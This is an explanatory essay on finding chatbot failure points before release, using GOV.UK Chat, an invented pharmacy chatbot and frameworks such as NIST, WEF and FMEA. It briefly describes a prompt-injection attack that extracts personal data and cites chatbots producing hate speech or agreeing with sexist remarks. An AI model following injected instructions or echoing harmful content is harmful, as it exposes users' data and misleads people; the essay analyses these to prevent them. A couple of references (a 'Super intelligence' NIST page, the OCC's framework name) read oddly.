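# Finding the failure points of a chatbot before release, and who answers for them

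## What a chatbot is made of and what a point of failure is

A chatbot, or conversational AI tool, answers people in natural language, by text or by voice. Shops, airlines, hospitals and government departments use chatbots to handle questions that staff would otherwise answer. Most chatbots now rely on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Under a growing number of frameworks, standards and laws, the organisations behind a chatbot should work out before release how it could fail, what they will do about each failure and who will answer for it. That work starts with the chatbot's parts, because a failure usually begins in one of them.

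The language model is only one part of a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. Its example of a system is a chatbot that combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the product around it. The deployer is the organisation that makes the chatbot available to users for its own purpose. One organisation can be both, and many chatbots have two developers, one for the model and one for everything else.

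Legal definitions differ slightly. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that orders a chatbot from a contractor and launches it under its own brand seems to fit that definition, even if it wrote none of the code.

### One message, there and back

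GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, is a useful example because its makers have published so much about how it works. The path below comes from two Government Digital Service publications, the official record *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025) and the engineering account *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

A person types a question into the GOV.UK app, which is the chatbot's interface. On first use, a few screens explain that AI produces the answers and that some may be wrong. The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, also advises people to double-check answers. The question then goes to the input filter, where software rejects it if it contains anything shaped like an email address, a phone number or a payment card number. A separate check blocks inappropriate questions, and a language model sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice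 and questions that official guidance might answer.

The system then adds two things to the question before passing it to the model that will write the answer. The first is the deployer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which here are to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and follow the house style. The second is a handful of passages from a searchable store, where the team keeps about 100,000 government pages cut into roughly 700,000 passages. A search step finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, favours the more current and relevant ones, and adds them to the model's input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

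The model writes a draft. In October 2025 the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running on Amazon's cloud. The government team neither trained nor altered the model. An output filter, which is also a language model, checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. If the draft passes, it goes to the user with links to its source pages.

Many chatbots also have tools and a way to hand the conversation over to staff. Tools connect the model to other systems so that it can look up an order or book an appointment, which means a wrong output can become a wrong action. GOV.UK Chat takes no actions on a user's behalf. The Government Digital Service record describes no hand-over to staff, and its entry under "human review" is about users, who can check the linked pages themselves, so the user is the last human check on each answer.

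### Who controls which part

In this arrangement, the deployer controls the filters, documents, instructions and interface, but buys the model from a supplier. The deployer can replace the model but cannot repair it.

The split depends on what the deployer buys. Microsoft divides an AI product into a platform layer (the model and the infrastructure it runs on), an application layer and a usage layer. It advises organisations to start with finished products, which it sells, because these leave them the least to take care of. The advice is reasonable for a small deployer, but a deployer that buys a finished chatbot cannot change most of its parts.

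The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, divides responsibility more finely. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) works through an attack in which someone slips hostile instructions into a customer-service chatbot's input and extracts personal data from a connected database. The model's maker answers for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting it. The cloud platform answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, the application developer for input checks and limits on data access, and the deploying organisation for its decision about which data the chatbot could reach. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but a single failure can still involve several parties, as this attack involved four.

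In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. The chatbot uses a document store to answer questions about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and medicines, and it can hand a customer over to a pharmacist. The chain buys access to a model from an AI company and has hired a software contractor to build the rest. The chain is the deployer, and the AI company and the contractor are both developers.

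| Part | In the invented pharmacy chatbot | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Chat window on the website, with a line warning of possible mistakes | Chain chooses the wording, contractor builds it |
| Input filter | Blocks abuse and payment card numbers | Chain sets the rules, contractor builds it |
| Instructions | "Answer only from the documents. Be brief and friendly." | Chain |
| Documents and search | Branch details, prescription rules, one page per medicine | Chain owns the pages, contractor built the loading and the search |
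| Model | Bought-in large language model | AI company |
| Tool | Looks up the status of a repeat prescription | Contractor built the link, chain runs the records |
| Output filter | Checks tone, personal data and whether the answer matches the documents | Chain sets the rules, contractor builds it |
| Hand-over | A pharmacist takes over if the customer asks for a person or the search finds nothing | Chain |

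### From fault to harm

Suppose a customer types: "I've just found out I'm pregnant. Is benazepril still OK?" Benazepril is a blood-pressure medicine that can injure a developing foetus, so the chatbot should tell the customer to contact a doctor or pharmacist straight away. Instead, it replies that most people can take this medicine during pregnancy, using a sentence from the page on Benadryl, an allergy medicine. The pair of names comes from *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, in which a speech recogniser confuses the two. The thesis also sets out the chain of terms that safety engineers use to analyse such an event.

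A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition in some part, and it may go unnoticed. The fault in the pharmacy's chatbot dates from months ago, when the contractor loaded the medicine pages using a script that cut them into passages and dropped the headings that named the medicine. Every page has a paragraph on pregnancy in much the same words, so without headings the search cannot distinguish one medicine's paragraph from another's. (The GOV.UK team keeps the headings attached to its passages.) Nobody at the chain has noticed, because the chatbot still answers questions about Sunday opening correctly.

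A *failure* happens when a part stops performing its required function. The search should return a passage about the medicine in the question, and here it does not. The *failure mode* is the way the part fails, which here is returning a passage about a different medicine. How a part fails matters at least as much as whether it fails. If the search had returned nothing, that would also have been a failure, but the hand-over rule would have brought in a pharmacist.

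The later parts of the chatbot then work correctly but pass the error on. The model follows its instructions and answers from the passage, and the output filter finds that the answer agrees with the passage. The Government Digital Service's evaluation of GOV.UK Chat treats "groundedness", meaning that an answer sticks to the retrieved content, as a separate criterion from factual accuracy. The pharmacy's filter tests only for groundedness, so it doesn't detect when an answer is based on the wrong page.

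The false reassurance now on the customer's screen is a *hazard*, which in the clinical definition Aftab adopts is "a potential source of harm to a patient". *Harm* is the injury, which follows only if the customer relies on the answer and keeps taking the tablets. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, adds a step between hazard and harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) explains that, under the standard, a hazard becomes a hazardous situation once a person is exposed to it. A locked room can prevent people from being exposed to a hot surface, but a chatbot has very little protection of that kind because it shows its answer to the person concerned as soon as it has one.

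Sources define "hazard" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines it as a condition, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an event or activity. For a chatbot, the most practical definition is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions.

There is no such disagreement over *risk*, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Khlaaf illustrates the step from hazard to risk with a language model whose output is biased against some groups. The severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

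Ratings on scales like that depend on what the assessor counts. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot answers 40,000 questions a month, and one in 200 is about a medicine in pregnancy (these figures are invented too). If the search picks the wrong medicine for one in ten of those, and one in twenty of the resulting answers wrongly clears a dangerous drug, the chatbot gives one dangerous answer a month. That looks negligible as a rate of one in 40,000 questions, but it affects about a dozen customers a year.

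These terms also show where to intervene. Aftab separates preventive controls, which keep a fault from causing a failure, from mitigating controls, which keep a failure from leading to harm. The contractor could make the search discard any passage that does not name the medicine in the question. The pharmacy chain could send every pregnancy question to a pharmacist, which would protect customers even from faults that nobody has found.

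### Points of failure, bad answers and harmful designs

A point of failure is a place in the system, its use or its surroundings where something can go wrong. The script that loaded the pharmacy's pages was a point of failure from the day the contractor ran it, long before anybody asked about benazepril. A bad answer, by contrast, is a single output. Many bad answers are harmless, such as a rambling reply about parking, and one can have several possible origins. The benazepril reply might equally have come from an out-of-date page, or from the model producing a false statement with no source behind it, known as a hallucination. If the chain only corrects the benazepril reply, the next customer can get the same false reassurance about another drug. The Government Digital Service likewise rules out fixes aimed at single questions, because guidance runs to hundreds of thousands of pages and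 an improvement has to work across all of them.

A dangerous answer can also look normal. *Classification of Failures in the Perception of Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, Shah and Habli, 2021) sketches a voice chatbot that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy. The patient gives a weight of 160 pounds, but the speech recogniser records 116. The formula for the third trimester divides the weight by 2.2 to get kilograms and multiplies by 0.9, so the chatbot recommends 47.45 units in a fluent sentence. The true weight calls for about 65.5 units, which makes the recommended dose more than a quarter too low.

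*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by location, which gives an assessor three places to look: the model's own reasoning, the input and context that reach it, and the surrounding system and its operation. There is some evidence that the surrounding system deserves more attention than it gets. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures reported by people running open-source language models on their own machines, traces the main reliability problems to environment, configuration and deployment more than to flaws in the models themselves. This finding applies only partly to chatbots that serve customers, because the study relies on users reporting what they notice, and a customer who has received wrong advice about a medicine often doesn't know there is anything to report.

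A chatbot can create a hazard even when no part of it fails. Suppose a customer whose asthma inhaler is empty asks the pharmacy chatbot how to reorder it, and the chatbot replies, correctly, that the order will be ready in three days. Nobody designed the chatbot to ask how much medicine was left, so by the definitions above no part had a fault and there was no failure. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system that meets its intent as safe, when safety engineering also has to deal with the harm a system does while meeting its specification. In an example from self-driving cars, one requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this and still cause a crash, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make other road users brake, accelerate or corner too hard.

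### Responsible AI, and why the work comes before release

Organisations often file this kind of work under "responsible AI". In a 2023 essay collection from ATSE, Australia's academy of technological sciences and engineering, Jon Whittle, director of the Australian research agency Data61, defines the term as developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while minimising the risk of negative consequences. This definition is so broad that almost nobody could object to it. Whittle's practical questions are more useful. He asks whether an organisation has considered what can go wrong or has assumed that the AI will work as intended, and whether its idea of responsible AI is specific enough to be falsifiable. "Our chatbot gives responsible health information" is too vague to falsify, but anyone with access to the chat logs can check whether "No answer about a medicine in pregnancy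 goes out without a pharmacist" is true.

Asking these questions early is important for a chatbot. A fault in the chain's document store misleads everyone who asks a similar question, in every branch's area, until somebody spots it, whereas a pharmacist who misremembers a leaflet misleads the customer at the counter. Aftab and colleagues likewise note that failures in clinical chatbots can affect many patients at once, and conclude that developers must consider them before deployment.

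Recalling a chatbot after release does not correct advice that people have already read. Under the AI Act's definitions, as the European Commission publishes them, a "recall" means getting a system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, all of which affect only the system.

Assessment on paper will miss things too, and some faults show up only in real use. Opening a chatbot to people gradually limits how many of them a missed fault can reach. The Government Digital Service limited its 2025 test to at most 2,000 users over four weeks, and in May 2026 it announced that it was opening the chatbot to everyone who uses the app. Keeping records also helps. GOV.UK Chat stores its questions and answers for twelve months, and the pharmacy chain could search similar logs to find every conversation in which a customer received the wrong paragraph. But even after the contractor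 has put the headings back, the chain can't contact the customer who asked about benazepril, because that customer used the website without giving a name.

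## What the frameworks ask developers and deployers before release

Nobody at the pharmacy chain knew that the contractor's script had dropped the headings, and no rule required anyone to check. Since 2018, technology companies, researchers, standards bodies and a UN agency have published frameworks for responsible chatbots that set out what a team should consider, write down and check before release. Most are voluntary, and some would have brought the chain much closer than others to finding the faulty script.

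### Chatbot guidance from 2018 to 2023

Microsoft's *Responsible bots*, a list of ten guidelines, came out in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Under the first, developers should state the bot's purpose and take special care if people will rely on it for consequential matters such as work, money or health. They should also tell users that it is a bot, pass the conversation to a person when it exceeds the bot's competence, respect cultural norms and guard against misuse, and keep the bot reliable. Microsoft's training page *Summary and resources* restates the other five, which cover fairness, privacy, data, accessibility and responsibility. It words the last as "You are responsible for your bot's actions."

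In its announcement, Microsoft (2018) called the guidelines a work in progress and said they drew on lessons from its own products, including the assistant Cortana and the chatbot Zo. The trade site DevClass noted in *Microsoft chatbot guidelines aim to keep talk online* that the announcement left out Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began producing hate speech within a day of its launch on Twitter in 2016.

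A year later, in *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI*, Microsoft described how its marketing team had used three of the guidelines. The team was building an assistant that emails potential customers to find out whether they want Microsoft products. Before building it, the team wrote a document setting out the assistant's tasks, technical needs, expected benefits and business goals. Writing it helped the team identify two situations where the assistant could fail and a person would be needed. One was a reply too long or complicated for the assistant to interpret, and the other was a request it had no prepared answer for, such as a student asking about a product without meaning to buy it. The team also uses a dashboard to track measures such as how often the assistant interprets a customer's intent correctly. This is Microsoft's own account, and the stakes were low because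 the assistant's failures mostly meant lost sales.

Health care needed a more detailed framework, and the Covid-19 pandemic made the need urgent. Organisations built more than 1,000 pandemic-related chatbots on Microsoft's health-care platform alone. The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) consists of ten principles, such as safety, efficacy and accountability, and 75 recommended actions, each with a stage and a responsible party. Developers lead during development, health-care providers when they first deploy the chatbot, and regulators once it is in wide use.

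During development, the team decides which actions the chatbot may take alone, which only a person may take and which the two share, and designs a hand-off for when the AI fails. For deployment, the organisation asks the developer for evidence that the chatbot works, trains staff on when and how to step in, and keeps a record of the chatbot's mistakes to share with developers and regulators. Audits of the developer's documentation follow later, some of them unplanned.

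The request for evidence would have helped the pharmacy chain most. If the chain had asked the contractor to show that the search finds the right medicine, they might have found the missing headings before launch. But the action is only to request "evidence of efficacy", and the contractor could have met that request with a high score on questions about opening hours.

Researchers at Facebook, Heriot-Watt University and elsewhere started from the conversation itself. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sorted dangerous replies into three types. ("E2E", or end-to-end, means that a model learns to converse directly from large collections of dialogue, with no separate step for working out what the user wants.)

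- **Instigator.** The chatbot itself produces harmful content, as Tay did.
- **Yea-sayer.** The chatbot goes along with harmful content from the user. When a tester claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's Zo replied "Heck women:(".
- **Impostor.** The chatbot gives unsafe counsel where the user needs an expert. In research by Bickmore and colleagues in 2018, a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks were allowed that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The potential harm was death.

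The types of failure need different fixes. Cleaning the training data can make a model less offensive, but Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data still responded badly to abuse. To avoid the yea-sayer and impostor effects, a chatbot has to recognise what kind of situation it is in.

The pharmacy's reply about benazepril is an impostor failure, a label that describes the reply but not its origin. The classification also leaves out leaks of personal information and worse performance for some groups of users, which Dinan and colleagues discuss only briefly.

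The same group worked out a procedure for deciding whether and how to release a chatbot. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, present it in eight steps. They wrote for researchers, and one of their two invented cases is a small public demo of a chatbot. For a demo like that, the team would work through the following:

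1. **Intended use.** Write down what the release is for and which other uses people might find for it, and check later whether the aim has drifted.
2. **Audience.** Describe who will use the chatbot, how many they are, which languages they speak and how much they know about the limits of such systems.
3. **Envisioned impact.** Set out possible benefits and harms, starting with what happened when others released something similar.
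4. **Impact investigation.** Estimate how often the model behaves inappropriately, using human raters or automatic tools, and let a small group that resembles the audience try it.
5. **Wider viewpoints.** Consult subject experts and people from the communities concerned, at every step.
6. **Policies.** Limit access, for example with a minimum age, a password or a cap on the number of users, and be ready to withdraw it.
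7. **Transparency.** Tell users that they are talking to a machine, who is responsible for it, what harms are known and how to report an error.
8. **Feedback.** Collect reports and use them to improve the model.

A deployer could follow the same steps. A cap on users, like the one the Government Digital Service set for its 2025 test, belongs in step six.

CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, organised the work by stage of development. Its catalogue holds 63 "patterns", or reusable solutions to recurring problems: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product itself. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies the catalogue to a financial-services chatbot that runs on IBM's Watson Assistant. Staff write this kind of chatbot's answers in advance and the software picks one by working out what the customer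 wants, so it can pick the wrong answer but cannot invent one. For each of six stages, from planning to monitoring, a table lists the tasks, the people who do them, the risks and the patterns to apply.

The planning stage includes collecting "user stories", short statements of what somebody wants from the chatbot. In one example, an Indigenous customer wants answers in an Indigenous language as well as English. The team turns this into a requirement that every response offer that option, then traces it through the design and the code to a test. The requirement is specific enough to be falsifiable, which is what Jon Whittle, one of the co-authors, wants from responsible AI.

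### Frameworks for AI of every kind

A chatbot team may also work under a general framework. The best known in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Organisations follow it voluntarily. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and procedures across the whole organisation, while "map", "measure" and "manage" apply to a particular system.

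Map comes closest to a search for failures. The team records what the system is for, who will use it and where, which laws apply, and what the system can and cannot do. It then lists the risks in each component, including components from suppliers, and the likely effects on people. The organisation uses this record to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. The pharmacy chain would at least have had to list the contractor's document store as a component with its own risks.

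In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, describes twelve risks and suggests actions under the same four functions. The risks include "confabulation" (hallucination), over-reliance by users and weaknesses in components from suppliers.

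The framework is now under revision, partly for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described version 1.0 as under revision, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified in September 2026, still lists the framework. If a team uses the framework as a checklist, deleting "misinformation" could remove a reminder directly relevant to chatbots, although false answers may well stay on the list under another name.

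ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard, gives guidance on when to write an impact assessment, who should write and approve it, and what to record about a system's foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment should cover failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children 3.0* (December 2025) addresses governments and businesses and starts from children's rights. This focus can expose a gap that the other frameworks might miss. The pharmacy chain pictured adults ordering prescriptions, but a thirteen-year-old can ask about painkillers in the same chat window.

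### Who answers, and who reads the answers

| Framework | Who does the work | What they examine | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's bot guidelines | The bot's developers | One bot and its purpose | Nobody outside has to |
| World Economic Forum's Chatbots RESET | Developer, health-care provider and regulator | A use in health care | Regulators, through audits and records of mistakes |
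| Release steps by Bergman and colleagues | Researchers who built the model | One release to one audience | Users and other researchers, in summary |
| CSIRO catalogue, as Lu and colleagues apply it | Chatbot owner, subject experts, developers, testers and operators | Each stage of development | A risk committee, with release reports for regulators and customers |
| NIST's framework | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | A system in its setting | Nobody outside has to |

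Chatbots RESET is unusual in giving the developer and the deployer separate leading roles. Under the other frameworks, two suppliers in the same chain would first have to agree on who writes what, a problem CoSAI's division of responsibility addresses.

Self-assessment is easier to neglect if nobody outside the organization will read it, but in regulated industries somebody may. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework for its examiners to evaluate how banks use AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in customer service and other activities. Its components include a defined purpose, testing, documentation and independent challenge. A bank that filled in a framework carelessly would have to explain the result to an examiner, whereas the pharmacy chain could keep its answers private.

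### Grading the risk, and deciding not to build

The World Economic Forum sorts chatbots into four types, from Type I (low risk) to Type IV (very high risk), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the chatbot's information matters to decisions about care. It adapted this classification from one that medical-device regulators use for software. The type determines which actions are optional, suggested or required. Unlike most risk ratings, it does not account for how likely harm is.

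The framework's examples are a bigger problem, because they can conflict with its grid, and two conscientious teams could end up with different duties for the same product. Type I, "information only", includes addresses and office hours, but also medicine dosage and drug interactions. A team that followed these examples would put the pharmacy chatbot in Type I, the lowest class, while a team that used the grid might decide that a medicine that can injure a foetus makes the situation critical, which would put even a chatbot that only informs care in Type II.

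Users of NIST's framework estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact on a scale they choose, and organisations using ISO/IEC 42005 also choose their own scales. Bergman and colleagues prefer to measure how often the model misbehaves. Any of these measures would be more informative for the pharmacy chain than a Type I label, but only if someone counted answers about medicines in pregnancy separately.

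A team can also decide not to build the chatbot, or to build only part of it. Microsoft's training page *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* recommends careful implementation "or, often, no implementation at all" for bots that deal with subjects such as extremism, drugs or violence. A team's first decision under NIST's Map function can be not to proceed, and ISO/IEC 42005 asks organisations to set thresholds for uses they want to restrict. Bergman and colleagues treat whether to release a chatbot as an open question, and note that the makers of Meena, a Google chatbot, gave safety as a reason for not releasing it.

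The option to reject a chatbot outright is harder to find in the other frameworks. The World Economic Forum puts a chatbot that writes treatment plans in its highest class, which requires more actions but does not ban the chatbot. CSIRO's catalogue includes an "AI suitability assessment", which, judging by its name, would ask whether a job needs AI at all, but Lu and colleagues leave it out of their table for the financial chatbot. At the planning stage, they check whether the chatbot's purpose is unethical, and few banks are likely to say that it is.

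The pharmacy chain's realistic choice would be to limit the subjects the chatbot covers. It could let the chatbot answer questions about opening hours and leave questions about medicines in pregnancy to pharmacists. But Bergman and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids too many subjects also withholds safe, general advice that people can read on any public health website.

### Safety as the ability to adapt

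Bergman and colleagues want the safety of chatbots that talk about anything to mean that users, developers and technology can together anticipate new threats and changes in values, rather than "the absence of risk". All this paperwork encourages the notion they reject, that a team can list the dangers and reduce them until the chatbot is safe.

They argue that a chatbot can produce a vast number of replies, and the meaning of each depends on the conversation around it, so no team can check every combination before release. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", which is harmless unless it follows a hateful remark. Ideas of what is offensive also differ between cultures and change over time, so a chatbot that was acceptable last year may not be this year, even if nobody has altered it. Some harms also take years to appear. Bergman and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot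 for lonely people, some of whom gradually lose patience with human company. A test before launch would be unlikely to detect this.

If Bergman and colleagues are right, a chatbot's safety depends partly on whether the team can learn of problems after release, change the system quickly and withdraw it if necessary. They therefore favour methods that let developers adjust a model fast, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or controls on its output while it runs. They also want teams to keep checking whether their tests still measure the right thing.

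This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have ruled out every failure, but it is less useful for holding a team to account. It is hard to say what would refute a team's claim to be good at anticipating threats, whereas a fixed rule about pregnancy answers can be proved wrong.

The benazepril fault also had little to do with shifting values or endless possible replies. Anyone who read a few of the stored passages would have seen that the headings were missing. Adapting after release would have been too late for the first customers, who had no reason to report anything.

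Bergman and colleagues do allow fixed limits. They borrow the "value dam", which rules out any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose, and suggest that a team could express one as a threshold. The pharmacy chain could set such a limit for dangers it already knows about, like medicines in pregnancy, and rely on adaptation for the rest. It is unknown whether this works in practice. They call their paper theoretical, and both of its cases are hypothetical.

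### Topics without a method

A more practical complaint is that these frameworks name topics but leave the team to find the failures. Lu and colleagues similarly consider AI ethics principles too abstract for practitioners. They add that the guidebooks, question banks and checklists that followed tend to be ad hoc and don't cover a system's whole life cycle.

Their own table has the same weakness. The only risk it lists at the deployment stage is "risk at scale". One of the risks at the implementation stage is "misconfiguration", which describes the pharmacy's fault fairly well but gives a developer no reason to open the document store and look for headings. The first pattern at each of the six stages is a responsible AI risk assessment, which is circular as a way to find risks.

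The World Economic Forum says the actions it recommends are starting points and do not cover every scenario. Dinan and colleagues go further than most by supplying automatic tests. They warn that these are first checks, which can reveal particular errors but can't prove there are none.

A list of topics can still be useful. Microsoft's marketing team found its two hand-off situations with little more than a document and some thought, and a small deployer can do the same. But people could foresee those failures by imagining a customer's email. To find the missing headings at the pharmacy chain, somebody had to look at how the contractor had loaded the pages.

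How teams use frameworks matters as much as what is in them. Lu and colleagues report, from their dealings with industry, that organisations rely heavily on project teams to assess themselves. The teams usually use checklists, conversations and information sheets rather than formal techniques, because most organisations lack the people to examine each AI project in depth. Committees for different kinds of risk compete for resources, and staff come to see risk management as "forced and meaningless". These are impressions from early 2023, and Lu and colleagues don't give the number of organisations they are based on. If they are typical, the contractor who loaded the pharmacy's pages would probably also be the person who confirms on a checklist that the search works.

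CSIRO's catalogue includes more formal techniques, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a governance pattern in which a team asks how each part of a system can fail. Lu and colleagues do not assign FMEA to any stage in their table for the financial chatbot.

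## Going through a chatbot part by part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team examines every part of a system in turn, so it would have checked the pharmacy's document store whether or not anyone suspected a fault there. The method comes from the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Its main weakness is that the team can only analyze the failures it thinks of.

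### Filling in a worksheet

The team should include people who know different parts of the system. They start by drawing the path a request takes, as with the GOV.UK question earlier. For each part, they write down its function, every way that function could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. One function can have several failure modes, and each gets its own row. The pharmacy's search, for example, could return nothing, a passage about the wrong medicine, or the right passage too late.

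Each row then gets three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect could be, and occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to notice, so a 1 means that somebody will almost certainly notice it in time and a 10 that almost nobody would. Written descriptions define the numbers. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports a hospital scale on which an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months and a 9 meant once every three or four days. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which can range from 1 to 1,000.

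Part of a worksheet for the pharmacy chatbot might look like this. All the scores are invented.

| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: find passages about the medicine in the question | Returns a passage about another medicine | Loading script dropped the headings | Customer keeps taking a medicine that can injure a foetus | 9 | 5 | 9 | 405 |
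| Documents: hold current advice | A page is out of date | Nobody has the job of updating it | Customer follows an old dose | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Input filter: block payment card numbers | Blocks prescription numbers too | Both have 16 digits | Customer has to phone the branch | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |
| Prescription tool: show the customer's own order | Shows somebody else's order | Tool matches on name alone | A stranger learns what someone is taking | 6 | 2 | 7 | 84 |
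| Hand-over: bring in a pharmacist when a customer needs one | Does not react to a report of an overdose | Rule looks only for requests for a person and empty searches | Customer dies without help | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The team works down from the highest number, choosing an action and an owner for each row. For the first row, the contractor could put the headings back and add a check to the output filter that the passage names the medicine in the question. The team then scores the row again. Occurrence might fall from 5 to 2 and detection from 9 to 4. Severity stays at 9 because a wrong answer that gets through is as dangerous as before. The new number would be 72.

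That second score is still an estimate. The method doesn't require the team to test the repaired search with a thousand pregnancy questions, though they would learn far more from that than from the drop from 405 to 72.

The first row is also easy to write with hindsight. Before the launch, somebody would have had to know that the search relies on headings, and the contractor's developer was the person most likely to know. If the chain had held the meeting without the contractor, it might well have written only "search fails" in that row.

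### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The overdose is the only failure on the worksheet in which a customer dies, and it ranks last. It scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 because few people report an overdose to a pharmacy's website and, we assume, a pharmacist monitors the live chats. The blocked prescription numbers are a nuisance but score 4 × 6 × 4 = 96, so a team with time for only three rows would fix them and not the overdose.

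The scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The choice of numbers is arbitrary as long as they keep the same order, yet it can change how the failures rank. If the chain counted a death as 20 instead of 10, the order of the severities would stay the same, but the overdose would score 120 and rank above the blocked numbers.

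Shebl and colleagues describe further oddities, drawing on work by an engineer named Bowles. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 gives only 120 different products, so 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. An RPN of 60 can come from 24 different combinations. One is the overdose, and another is a trivial fault that nobody notices, with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 10. Rows scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second, so severity counts for least in the rows where the harm is grave and rare.

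Some later versions of FMEA avoid multiplying the three scores. The US Veterans Administration designed one for health care in 2001, with four-point scales. A team considers severity and probability first, and detection only for failures that a decision tree marks for further action. In 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the RPN with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority.

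Another option is a grid of severity against likelihood, such as the five-by-five NHS grid that Aftab uses in the York thesis. On that grid, a catastrophic harm with a low likelihood scores 4 out of 5, which means it must be eliminated or controlled. A minor harm never scores more than 3, however often it happens. The judgements are as subjective as before, but the grid's designers have to decide openly how a rare death compares with a frequent nuisance.

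The RPN is still in use. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes its introduction in a Finnish children's hospital department, where staff analysed eight processes, found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. Staff had proposed 19 topics but did not complete seven of them because the participants had no time.

Time is a serious obstacle. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, calculated from published hospital studies that a typical FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. The Finnish teams spent between 6 and 18 hours per process, but each found only 5 to 11 failure modes. A small deployer could spare the time for the Finnish version, but a list that short might not include something like the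 missing headings.

### Guide words

An FMEA includes only the failure modes that its team thinks of. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives the team prompts to reduce that problem. Chemical engineers developed it for substances flowing through a plant. The team takes one flow at a time and uses a fixed list of guide words to ask what would happen if there were no flow, more than intended, less than intended, or something other than intended. The team then looks for the causes of each deviation, whereas in FMEA it starts with a broken part and traces the effects.

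SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to information passing between pieces of software. It has five guide words. The analyst starts at the system's output and works backwards, filling in a table of deviations, causes and effects for each flow. One person can do it, so it is cheaper than HAZOP.

In the pharmacy chatbot, one such flow carries passages from the search to the language model. The guide words would produce something like this:

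- **Omission.** The search finds nothing for a misspelt "benazapril". The hand-over rule brings in a pharmacist, so little harm follows while one is on duty.
- **Commission.** The search supplies a passage when it shouldn't. A customer writes that a child has swallowed some tablets, and the search returns the page on storing medicines.
- **Early.** A customer asks "Can I take this while pregnant?" and sends the name of the medicine in a second message. The search has already run on the first.
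- **Late.** The passage arrives after the model has started its draft, and the model answers from whatever it learned in training.
- **Wrong value.** The passage is about a different medicine.

"Wrong value" leads to the missing headings, provided the analyst also asks what could cause it. "Commission" reveals a problem that a list of parts could easily hide. An empty search triggers the hand-over, so a search that returns even a useless passage prevents it, and the overdose in the worksheet could then go unanswered.

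### A list of the ways chatbots fail

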